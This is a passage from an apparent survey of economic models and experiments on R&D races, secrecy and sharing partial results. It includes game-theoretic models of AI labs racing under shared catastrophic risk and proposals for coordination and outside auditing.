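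Suppose the prize is $100 million, each firm's running cost is $1 million a year, and the leader knows that its rival has not yet found the new technology. If the leader patents and licenses it, the two firms together can expect $99.0 million. The rival could refuse the licence and use the old technology, which would be worth $15.8 million to it. The leader has to leave the rival at least that much and keeps $83.2 million.

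If the leader hides the discovery, the race takes longer and the firms together expect only $98.3 million. But the rival keeps looking for something the leader already has, and its position is worth only $13.4 million. The leader expects the remaining $84.9 million, so it hides the discovery.

Secrecy adds $0.7 million to the two firms' running costs, whatever the prize. The rival would gain $2.4 million from learning that it is behind, and this gain grows with the prize. In the example, the two amounts are equal when the prize is $29 million.

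That calculation leaves out the risk that the rival will later discover the same technology and patent it. A prior-use defence reduces the harm by letting a firm keep using a technology it developed in secret before another firm patented it. Kim and Poggi treat the strength of the defence as the probability that it succeeds. If the defence often fails, a firm that hides a discovery may have to pay its rival for a licence to use it.

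The next table gives the results for the example, in which the old technology is profitable only if the prize is at least $5 million.

| Chance that the prior-use defence succeeds | Firms patent and license if the prize is | Firms always hide if the prize is |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or less | any size | (they never always hide) |
| 80% | below $149 million | (they never always hide) |
| 90% | below $49 million | above $449 million |
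| 100% | below $29 million | above $29 million |

With a prize between the two limits, neither outcome is stable, and Kim and Poggi expect firms to patent some of the time. Strong prior-use protection and very high stakes together lead firms to conceal their discoveries, which slows innovation. In the example, the race lasts 21 months on average if the firms share the new technology and 25 if they hide it. Almost all the delay comes from the rival having to do without the technology, and its wasted research adds about nine days.

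Whether the stakes are high depends on the ratio of the prize to the yearly cost of research. A lab that spends $50 billion a year to win a $500 billion market has a ratio of 10, which is low enough for patenting in every row of the table. The leader's strong bargaining position also favours patenting, because a leader that had to split the gains from a licence more evenly would earn less from patenting and have more reason to hide the result. Without a patent or some other way to charge for the technology, the leader in this model has nothing to gain from sharing it.

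Kim and Poggi note that Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) also found that a large final reward can lead firms to withhold intermediate discoveries. The two models reach this result from rather different assumptions. In Chatterjee and colleagues' model, rivals can copy anything a firm discloses.

### Learning from a rival's progress, or from a rumour of it

Kim and Poggi assume that firms know from the start that the new technology can be found. If firms doubt this, a rival's progress can also encourage them. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) points out that a rival's success at an intermediate stage lowers a firm's chance of winning but may also show that the project is easier than the firm feared.

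Which effect is larger depends on how much the follower doubted that the problem was solvable. If two firms are level in the two-step race, work at fixed speeds, and think the problem is solvable with probability *p*, each puts its chance of winning at *p*/2. Once one firm takes the first step, both know that the problem is solvable, and the follower's chance of winning is 1/4. The news raises the follower's estimate of its chance if *p* was below one half and lowers it if *p* was above.

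Firms also learn from a lack of news. In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they spend less and may leave the race. In Song and Zhao's model, firms become pessimistic more slowly once they start hiding results, because a silent rival may be hiding a success.

Choi assumed that firms cannot hide their progress. In practice a lab may hear only a rumour, which could be wrong. Suppose a lab thinks a famous problem has a 5% chance of being solvable with present methods. An attempt costs $10 million and is certain to succeed if the problem is solvable. Success is worth $100 million. The expected return is $5 million, which is less than the cost, so the lab does not try.

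Then it hears that a rival is close to a solution. Suppose the lab would hear such a rumour 60% of the time if the problem were solvable, and 3% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is solvable is now

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.03 / 0.0585 ≈ 51%.

The expected return rises to about $51 million, so the attempt becomes worthwhile.

The rumour did not have to be very reliable. The attempt is worth making if the problem has at least a 10% chance of being solvable, and a rumour raises the lab's estimate from 5% to 10% if it is a little over twice as likely when the problem is solvable as when it is not. The lab would still go ahead if false rumours reached it 25% of the time, but not 30%. If it heard nothing, its estimate would fall to about 2%.

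A second, independent rumour of the same quality would raise the estimate from 51% to about 95%. But if both rumours came from the same person, the second would add almost nothing. Labs that hire from the same circle of researchers may often hear the same rumour several times.

So a leader that wants to keep others off a problem may have to hide that it is making progress, as well as its method. This is the opposite of Gill's advice to a leader with a fairly good result. In his model, the rival already knows that the project can succeed and wonders whether the leader is committed to it. The rival in the rumour example doesn't know whether the problem can be solved, so news of progress brings it into the race. According to one side in the Navier–Stokes dispute, a race began in roughly this way.

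### Rewards for sharing partial results

If firms and researchers hide partial results because only the final result is rewarded, one remedy is to reward the steps. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) calculates how large those rewards must be. It models a project as a set of tasks that build on one another, with a reward for whoever publishes the solution to each task first.

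In the simplest example, two equally able researchers face an early task and a late task that takes twice as long on average. A researcher who solves the early task and publishes gets the early reward and an even chance at the late one. A researcher who keeps the solution secret has a one-in-three chance of finishing the late task before the other solves the early one, and would then collect both rewards. Otherwise, the other researcher publishes the early solution first and takes that reward.

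One time in three, secrecy therefore raises the chance of winning the late reward from one-half to certainty, an expected gain of one-sixth of that reward. It also loses the early reward two times in three, so it is worthwhile only if the late reward is more than four times the early one.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that rewards proportional to difficulty are enough to make sharing an equilibrium. In the example, the late reward would be twice the early one, well under the limit. When each task depends on the one before, the rewards need not be exactly proportional. The early reward must be at least a fraction of its proportional share, equal to the strongest researcher's share of everyone's combined ability. That fraction is one half for two equal researchers and 80% if one of them has 80% of the ability. It is higher when the leader is stronger because a stronger leader is more likely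 to finish the next task before anyone catches up.

The gains from sharing can be large. Suppose ten equally able researchers face a chain of ten tasks, each of which would take one researcher a year on average. If they share every solution, they finish in an average of one year, compared with between five and six years for the fastest of them if they all work in secret. The one-year figure assumes that ten people solve a task ten times as fast as one, which is optimistic.

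The scheme requires whoever sets the rewards to know roughly how hard each task is. With two equally able researchers, it still works if these estimates are wrong by up to a third in either direction. If one researcher has 80% of the other's ability, the estimates can be wrong by only 11%. Errors of that size are likely in research nobody has done before.

Sharing is also each researcher's best choice only if the others share. With more than two researchers, the model may have other equilibria in which people hide results. Banerjee and colleagues showed that, in a chain of tasks with proportional rewards, sharing becomes the only equilibrium if a group with more ability than any single outsider commits to sharing in advance. They compare this to the Polymath project, in which a core group of mathematicians committed to working on open problems in public online discussions, and others joined.

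Rewards that encourage sharing can also send everyone to the same task. This does no harm if some researchers are better than others at everything, but it wastes the skills of specialists. For example, if there are ten separate tasks and ten researchers, each nine times as fast at their own speciality as at the other tasks, the group takes five years if it works through the tasks together, but less than three if each researcher does only their speciality.

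The most serious limit in applying Banerjee and colleagues' model to competing companies is its assumption that researchers cannot leave the scheme and have no other income. A company also earns money from customers, who pay for the finished product. In the two-task example, a lab that expected to make $10 billion from the late task would need at least $2.5 billion in return for publishing the early one. Scientific credit is rarely worth that much to a company, and nobody has offered to make up the difference.

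## Models of AI labs: openness, secrecy and speed

In the models above, firms can lose only money. Models of AI labs usually add a danger that grows when labs hurry and that all the competitors share. A spillover may then be welcome if it weakens the incentive to do research and unwelcome if it speeds research up.

Openness can mean that rivals learn how capable a lab is, how its methods work, or whether it is keeping a promise to slow down. Each kind of openness affects danger differently.

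### Knowing how strong a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. It is best known for its claim that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

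Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. A team that lowers its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and winning is worth *s* to it. But it also adds one point to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens half the time. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The table gives the risk for this and other two-team cases.

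| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When both capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 at full enmity therefore means an 80% risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the fewest safety precautions, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Two weak teams become a rare pairing as μ grows, whereas two teams quite often have similar capabilities, which is when safety is low if capabilities are public.

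The fourth row is an exception, because public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and there is little difference in capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share more in such cases and keep their knowledge private in others, but added that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

Total ignorance is always safest in this model, but labs that constantly test their own models cannot return to it. For them, the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge, and the result of that comparison depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score is certain to win.

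Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model of two states, a state with a lead of *d* has e^(*m* × *d*) to 1 odds of winning, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time if *m* is 6 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20.

In this model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads usually decide the race. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the change comes when *m* is about 6. Two states that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners if a tiny advantage settles the outcome. If luck plays a larger part, they have less reason to cut corners, and public knowledge helps because rivals who are far apart find this out and compete less.

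Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik publicly showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later. The cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, because they were chosen as illustrations and building more missiles is not quite a race to be first.

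A small lead might or might not be decisive for an AI lab. Customers switch models easily, which makes it less decisive. But some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed fear that the first lab to automate AI research could stay ahead for good, in which case a small lead could decide the race. The same disclosure might therefore be safe now but dangerous later. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb changed in this way. Early estimates of the uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, governments became much more secretive and more willing to take risks.

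In an extension of the model, the loser's safety choices also affect the risk of disaster. This is closer to a market where every lab releases models. Both states spend less on safety in this version, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

### Methods, safety work and capabilities

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected most openness to do good in the short run. In the long run, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably help, but openness about science, code and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between the leading developers just as very advanced AI arrives.

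Suppose a lab is six months ahead and a safety measure would delay it by four. It can adopt the measure and still be first. If its methods leak and its lead shrinks to two months, it has to choose between adopting the measure and staying first.

This argument assumes that a lab with time to spare would spend it on safety. A lab could instead use the time to get further ahead, and Bostrom saw it as an advantage of openness that it makes a monopoly on advanced AI less likely.

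A leak can also turn a cautious laggard into another source of danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competing states and finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Published methods could help it catch up.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan's model of three labs racing under a shared danger makes it possible to calculate how much publication changes their incentives. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5% on safety research, and the rest serves customers. The lab's payoff is

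*S* × e^(−*r* × *T*) × (*W* × *p* + *B*).

*S* is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, *T* is the number of months the lab takes to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and *r* is the monthly interest rate. *W* is the commercial prize, *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the lab is worth without it. Gan sets *W* at three times *B*.

Arriving first helps a lab win the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level.

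Suppose the three labs are level and one considers taking a month longer. The delay costs it 0.25% of its payoff in interest, and another 2.5% because its chance of the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. So the lab will wait only if the delay improves its chance of surviving by at least 2.75%.

Delay improves that chance because safety research has more time to make later models less dangerous. But each lab causes only a third of the danger, so waiting alone brings a third of the benefit that waiting together would. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's wait by all three would improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8.3%, for example from 25% to 27%. In general, the required improvement is

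*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π.

*N* is the number of labs, κ is the weight of a month's head start (0.075 here), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win (one half here).

If a common rule bound all three labs to the same pace, no lab would fall behind, so they would lose only the interest by waiting. They would also count the whole reduction in danger, and would therefore accept a month's delay for an improvement of 0.25%, a thirty-third of what a racing lab requires. The next table shows how the rule would affect the race.

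| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

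In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research has diminishing returns, so a lab that halves the share it spends on capability research takes 22 months instead of 18. To take 69 months, the labs must almost stop this research for years while their safety work continues. The payoff does not include what they would earn from customers in the meantime.

Gan says that all these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months and the 75%. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then chose κ to produce that share. The finding that the contest for the prize explains most of the hurry therefore follows partly from this choice.

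The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan first stops speed from affecting who wins the prize, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds. The average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%.

The scenario does not work if racing labs would finish in less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes them choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan also ran a slower version in which the race takes 36 months. The common rule lengthens that to 84 months and cuts the risk to 4%.

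The most important assumption is that safety research benefits from extra time. If labs learned nothing from that research, each month of delay would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer. Racing labs would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

### Publishing everything at once

The same arithmetic shows why Gan's labs slow to the coordinated pace if all three publish every capability finding immediately. The 2.5% loss from falling behind drops out of the calculation. Each lab's research moves all three forward by a third as much as if they had all done it. That research adds a third of the danger and saves a third of the time, so the lab weighs danger against interest in the same proportion as the whole industry would. It will accept a month's delay for an improvement of 0.25%, just as under the common rule.

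This is Gan's Proposition 3. As in the two-step race with a leak, nobody gains by being first. The delay in that race made the public wait for a useful invention, but here it gives safety research time to catch up.

Gan cautions that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Even a short delay matters. With Gan's figures, a lab four months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize about 40% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. Four months is roughly the average gap between closed and open models. Publishing only to domestic labs would require some way to keep others from getting access.

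The proposition also does not explain why a lab would publish. It describes what happens if all labs do, but each would gain by holding back a finding while the others shared theirs. Gan takes the danger to be AI that escapes its developers' control, so the proposition does not cover people who use a freely available model to do harm.

Partial openness could easily speed up the race by helping a follower catch up or by adding serious competitors. In Gan's model, two racing labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four or five devote 95%, the most the model allows. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four or five.

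But the effect of adding competitors is less clear than these figures suggest. The main version of Gan's model divides a fixed total danger among the labs, so each lab feels less responsible when there are more of them. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the incentive to race peaks at three labs, and a fourth may lead each lab to spend less on capability research. Total risk still rises as labs are added in all the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

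In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, having more teams can raise or lower the risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capabilities and enmity is 0.5, the risk at μ = 2 is 44% with five teams and 19% with two. At μ = 4, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%), because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to cut corners on safety.

Whether openness slows a race depends mainly on whether it removes the leader's advantage or only shrinks it. Full and immediate publication removes the advantage, but most actual releases only shrink it, and these models give no general reason to expect that to slow labs down.

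Openness about safety work is easier to defend. In Gan's model, a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research, perhaps because labs shared their findings, would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. They would respond by racing faster, which would raise the risk to 66%, but most of the benefit would remain.

### The White House accord

The five large American labs and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks these controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord sets no penalties and does not mention how fast labs may develop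 AI.

In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. It could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs did not also raise capability research from 50% of their computing power to the remaining 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

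A promise by one lab to slow down also has little effect. If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

A rule on speed could conflict with antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Each lab would also be tempted to break the rule in secret.

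### Watching for a rival that cheats

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such an agreement was very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to motivate their model, and later that year they wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* about the same problem.

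In the later model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a steady, slower pace. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond the level known to be safe. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

If the danger is small, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is large enough, the firms hold back for safety out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable. Each firm would prefer that both hold back, but neither gains by holding back alone against a rival that always races.

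In the middle range, each firm holds back because its rival would race too if it caught the firm racing. This threat works less well if firms can hide their progress until they release a product. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races unnoticed for six months gains a lead of three months' work at full speed. Its rival can then race too, but cannot erase the lead.

The longest lag between internal progress and release at which restraint can still hold depends on the danger. The next table gives this lag, calculated from the model's formula, assuming that racing at full speed would make a firm's profits grow by 50% a year if its rival stood still, that a rival's racing would shrink them by 45% a year, that the interest rate is 10%, and that safety advances at half of full speed.

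| Yearly rate of disaster above the safe level | Longest lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any |

The growth rates are invented, and other values would give quite different lags. The general pattern is more reliable, which is that firms need to see their rivals' progress sooner when they believe racing is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before release, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside each company. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but it does not require anyone to publish what they find.

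Restraint could also fail with perfect information, because racing remains a stable outcome in the middle range. Transparency therefore makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops developing AI cannot start again, and that the danger comes from developing stronger AI rather than from using existing AI. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where another month's progress would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than that month's risk of disaster, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops at that point can count on its rival to see this and stop too.

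If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, there can be an equilibrium in which neither firm stops, which makes disaster certain.

The firms may also suspect that the rival would never stop, whatever it saw. They race until disaster in every equilibrium if this suspicion is strong, and very probably stop if it is weak. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting until it has seen the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes stable again only when news travels faster still.

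Information can help in these models because firms meet repeatedly and can use it to reward restraint and punish cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but a team in *Racing to the Precipice* makes a single choice and can use what it knows about its rival only to decide how many safety precautions to skip. An audit may therefore increase the danger by revealing that a rival is close behind, but also reduce it by showing that the rival has kept its promise.

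### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also trade its knowledge for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper, models two states that do research on ordinary AI. Some discoveries cause accidents that hurt both states, and one discovery, which neither can predict, will prove transformative and give its owner a lasting advantage. The leader offers to share its older discoveries if the laggard does no research of its own. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes.

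The leader and the laggard can both benefit when the leader shares its technology. The leader is certain to be first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for it. Accidents become rarer because only one state tests new discoveries, and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

If ordinary AI is only slightly profitable, a laggard that is far enough behind will not race. If it is more profitable and the final prize is large, a deal in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard doesn't race is possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race for the prize. At two discoveries, both sides accept the deal. At three or more, the leader is safe enough that it won't share. When they made losing the final race less harmful, the deal became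 impossible at any gap because the leader had less to fear, so higher stakes can sometimes make cooperation easier.

A leader can sometimes keep a laggard out of the race by sharing knowledge when offering money would fail. If the leader pays the laggard to do nothing, it keeps getting further ahead until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader instead shares its older discoveries, the gap stays constant, so the laggard can always threaten to return to the race.

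Some deals hold even when monitoring is poor. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still prefer to keep its promise when the final discovery is far off or when accidents would be costly. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has found, the leader can share one discovery at fixed intervals instead. This arrangement may break down when a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, since the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

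Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states with nuclear weapons promised to share civilian nuclear technology with states that gave up trying to build the weapons. They report that historians disagree about whether the treaty was really an exchange of this kind. Some studies also found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, so trying to share only the harmless part of a technology may be risky.

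The comparison with AI labs is looser because there are more than two competitors. Two states can agree that one will leave the race, but there are at least three leading American labs and several serious competitors abroad. A lab that left the race in return for a rival's older methods would still face all the others.

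## Experiments with races and with sharing partial results

In the models so far, competitors respond sensibly to every lead, leak and danger. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by paying people to race one another in controlled experiments.

### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

In Harris and Vickers's model, a leader works harder than a follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, had people play this race and found only limited support for the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and followers kept competing as the gap widened. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, as predicted, but Zizzo suspected that people simply invest more the further they have progressed.

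Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end, which are more like the contest between AI labs for the best current model. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether rivals keep competing or one takes a permanent lead and total research falls. The players' behaviour changed far less than the theory predicts, and a lasting leader emerged in most versions. Their choices fitted a different theory, in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

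The most detailed laboratory results come from *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), in which 94 people in Montreal each ran ten races against changing opponents. The first player to collect 16 points won a prize worth five Canadian dollars, and players who tied split it. In each round a player could buy no points, one point for 5 cents or two for 20 cents. If both players bought points, each received an extra one as a spillover. In theory, players with equal points should both buy two every round, and a player who is two or more points behind should give up at once.

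Level players did try hardest, buying an average of 1.65 points a round in the longer races, compared with 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. People who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But followers gave up much more slowly than they should have. When they were two points behind, they bought the maximum 61% of the time and nothing only 21% of the time. When they were four points behind, they still bought the maximum 31% of the time.

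This persistence wasted money. In long races where one player started two points ahead, pairs earned 20% less than the most they could have earned together, although the predicted loss was zero. When the players started level, the loss was 27%, less than the predicted 38% because one player often pulled ahead and competition then eased.

Kassab and Xie's results support the prediction that leaders outwork followers, but Zizzo's do not. One possible reason is that progress in the Montreal races was certain, while luck played a part in Zizzo's, which gave followers more reason to keep going.

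Kassab and Xie also report that players invested more in the round after a spillover. This is weak evidence that spillovers encourage research, because a spillover happened only when both players had just invested, and people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next. Every race had the same spillover rule, so there were no races without spillovers for comparison. The spillover also gave both players the same extra point, so it never helped a follower catch up the way a leaked method would.

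Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied how fiercely firms compete once they have a product. According to Kassab and Xie, fiercer competition led players who were level to invest more and players who were behind to invest less. They also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could agree to do research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as the finish approached. An agreement between AI labs to go slowly might come under the same strain near the finish, when it matters most.

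### Programmers who could see one another's code

In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a contest much closer to real research. It took place on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions, and 733 people from 69 countries signed up, nearly half of them professionals and the rest students. They had two weeks to write a program to work out which gene segments make up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, as quickly and accurately as possible. The site scored each submission automatically, so contestants improved by submitting a program, seeing its score and trying again.

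Boudreau and Lakhani split the contestants at random into three groups with similar skills. In the closed group, nobody could read anyone else's code until the end. In the open group, contestants could read and reuse every submission immediately. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

Each group competed for $2,000. The closed group's money went to the five best programs each week. In the open group, half went to the five best and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

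| Result | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness discouraged effort, as the two-step race with a leak would suggest. Fewer people took part, and those who did submitted three programs each instead of seven. By their own estimates they worked 10 hours instead of 14, though only 60% answered that question. If those who didn't answer worked similar hours, the open group put in about half as many hours in total.

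The open group still produced the best program, because its members built on one another's work. Of the 33 people who submitted something, 30 read other contestants' code, and they looked at 34 programs each on average. They soon converged on a few promising approaches, while much of the closed group's effort went into weaker ones. Openness mainly helped the top contestants. A contestant needed a score of 94 to be in the top tenth of the open group and 47 in the closed group, but the median contestant did no better in the open group.

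Boudreau and Lakhani warn that openness will not always produce better results. The problem in their experiment rewarded steady improvement and gave instant, reliable scores. If the most promising early approach to a problem is a dead end, a group that converges on it could do worse than one whose members work separately. They expect the trade-off between effort and reuse to hold more generally.

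The main weakness is that each condition had only one group. Contestants in the open group influenced one another, so its 33 active members are not 33 independent tests. One brilliant programmer or one good early submission could explain much of the difference in the best scores. The mixed group came between the other two on every row of the table except the median, which is somewhat reassuring. The open group's top weekly prize was also $250 instead of $500, which may partly explain why the group put in less effort.

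Contestants in the closed group could see one another's scores throughout, so they knew what scores were possible and lacked only the methods. The contest therefore measures how much sharing methods helps when everyone already knows what is possible. It doesn't measure how much that knowledge itself helped. Rival AI labs are often in the closed group's position because they can test each other's products.

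### Racing when speed is risky

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added danger to the race. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both companies chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a little more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

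Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and players who tied won £1 each. However, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option.

When the maximum risk is 90%, a little corner-cutting raises a player's expected earnings, but a lot lowers them sharply. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and earns £1.18. A player who chooses the unsafe option exactly once wins by half a step, with a 10% risk of losing the money, and expects to earn £1.99. A player who chooses it every round also wins, but keeps the money only one time in ten and expects to earn 24 pence.

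Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

In the group with a 10% maximum, which they added later, the figure was 64%. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. In the 10% group, 69% of participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

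The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. The odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. This looks like the tit-for-tat behaviour seen in many repeated games, and it fits the fear that one lab's shortcuts lead others to take them too. But the analysis was exploratory, and the association may not be causal.

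The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing the unsafe option by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (*p* = 0.113) in another. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

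The rules may also explain why a losing player would take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so choosing the unsafe option could not hurt a player who was going to lose anyway. An experiment with a shared danger, as in Gan's model, might produce quite different behaviour.

### Small prizes and fixed rules

The largest single prize in these contests was $500, and most players raced for a few dollars. A follower in Montreal paid 20 cents for a round at full speed, and some may have thought the fun of trying to catch up was worth that. The finding that followers persist too long may not apply to a lab that has fallen behind and must decide whether to spend billions more. But companies may not behave as the theory predicts either, since their managers may be spending investors' money and risking their own reputations.

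Practice also matters. Kassab and Xie found that players moved closer to the predicted behaviour in the second half of each session. Companies can hire people to do the calculations, which should help, but they cannot learn by repeating a race to much stronger AI.

An online volunteer also decides alone and within two minutes. In a company, engineers, executives and directors may disagree about a risk, and regulators or customers may punish a bad decision years later. The finding that people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices is therefore weak evidence about whether a cautious chief executive makes a lab safer.

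These experiments do not test the predictions of Gill or of Kim and Poggi about when a leader will hide a partial result, because players had little control over what they shared. Kassab and Xie's players received spillovers automatically, and Boudreau and Lakhani's open group had to reveal every program it submitted. Participants in that group could keep a program secret only by delaying its submission, which meant not learning its score. The players in the laboratory races also knew exactly where the finish was and that they could reach it, which rules out informational spillovers.

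### Role-playing games and AI players

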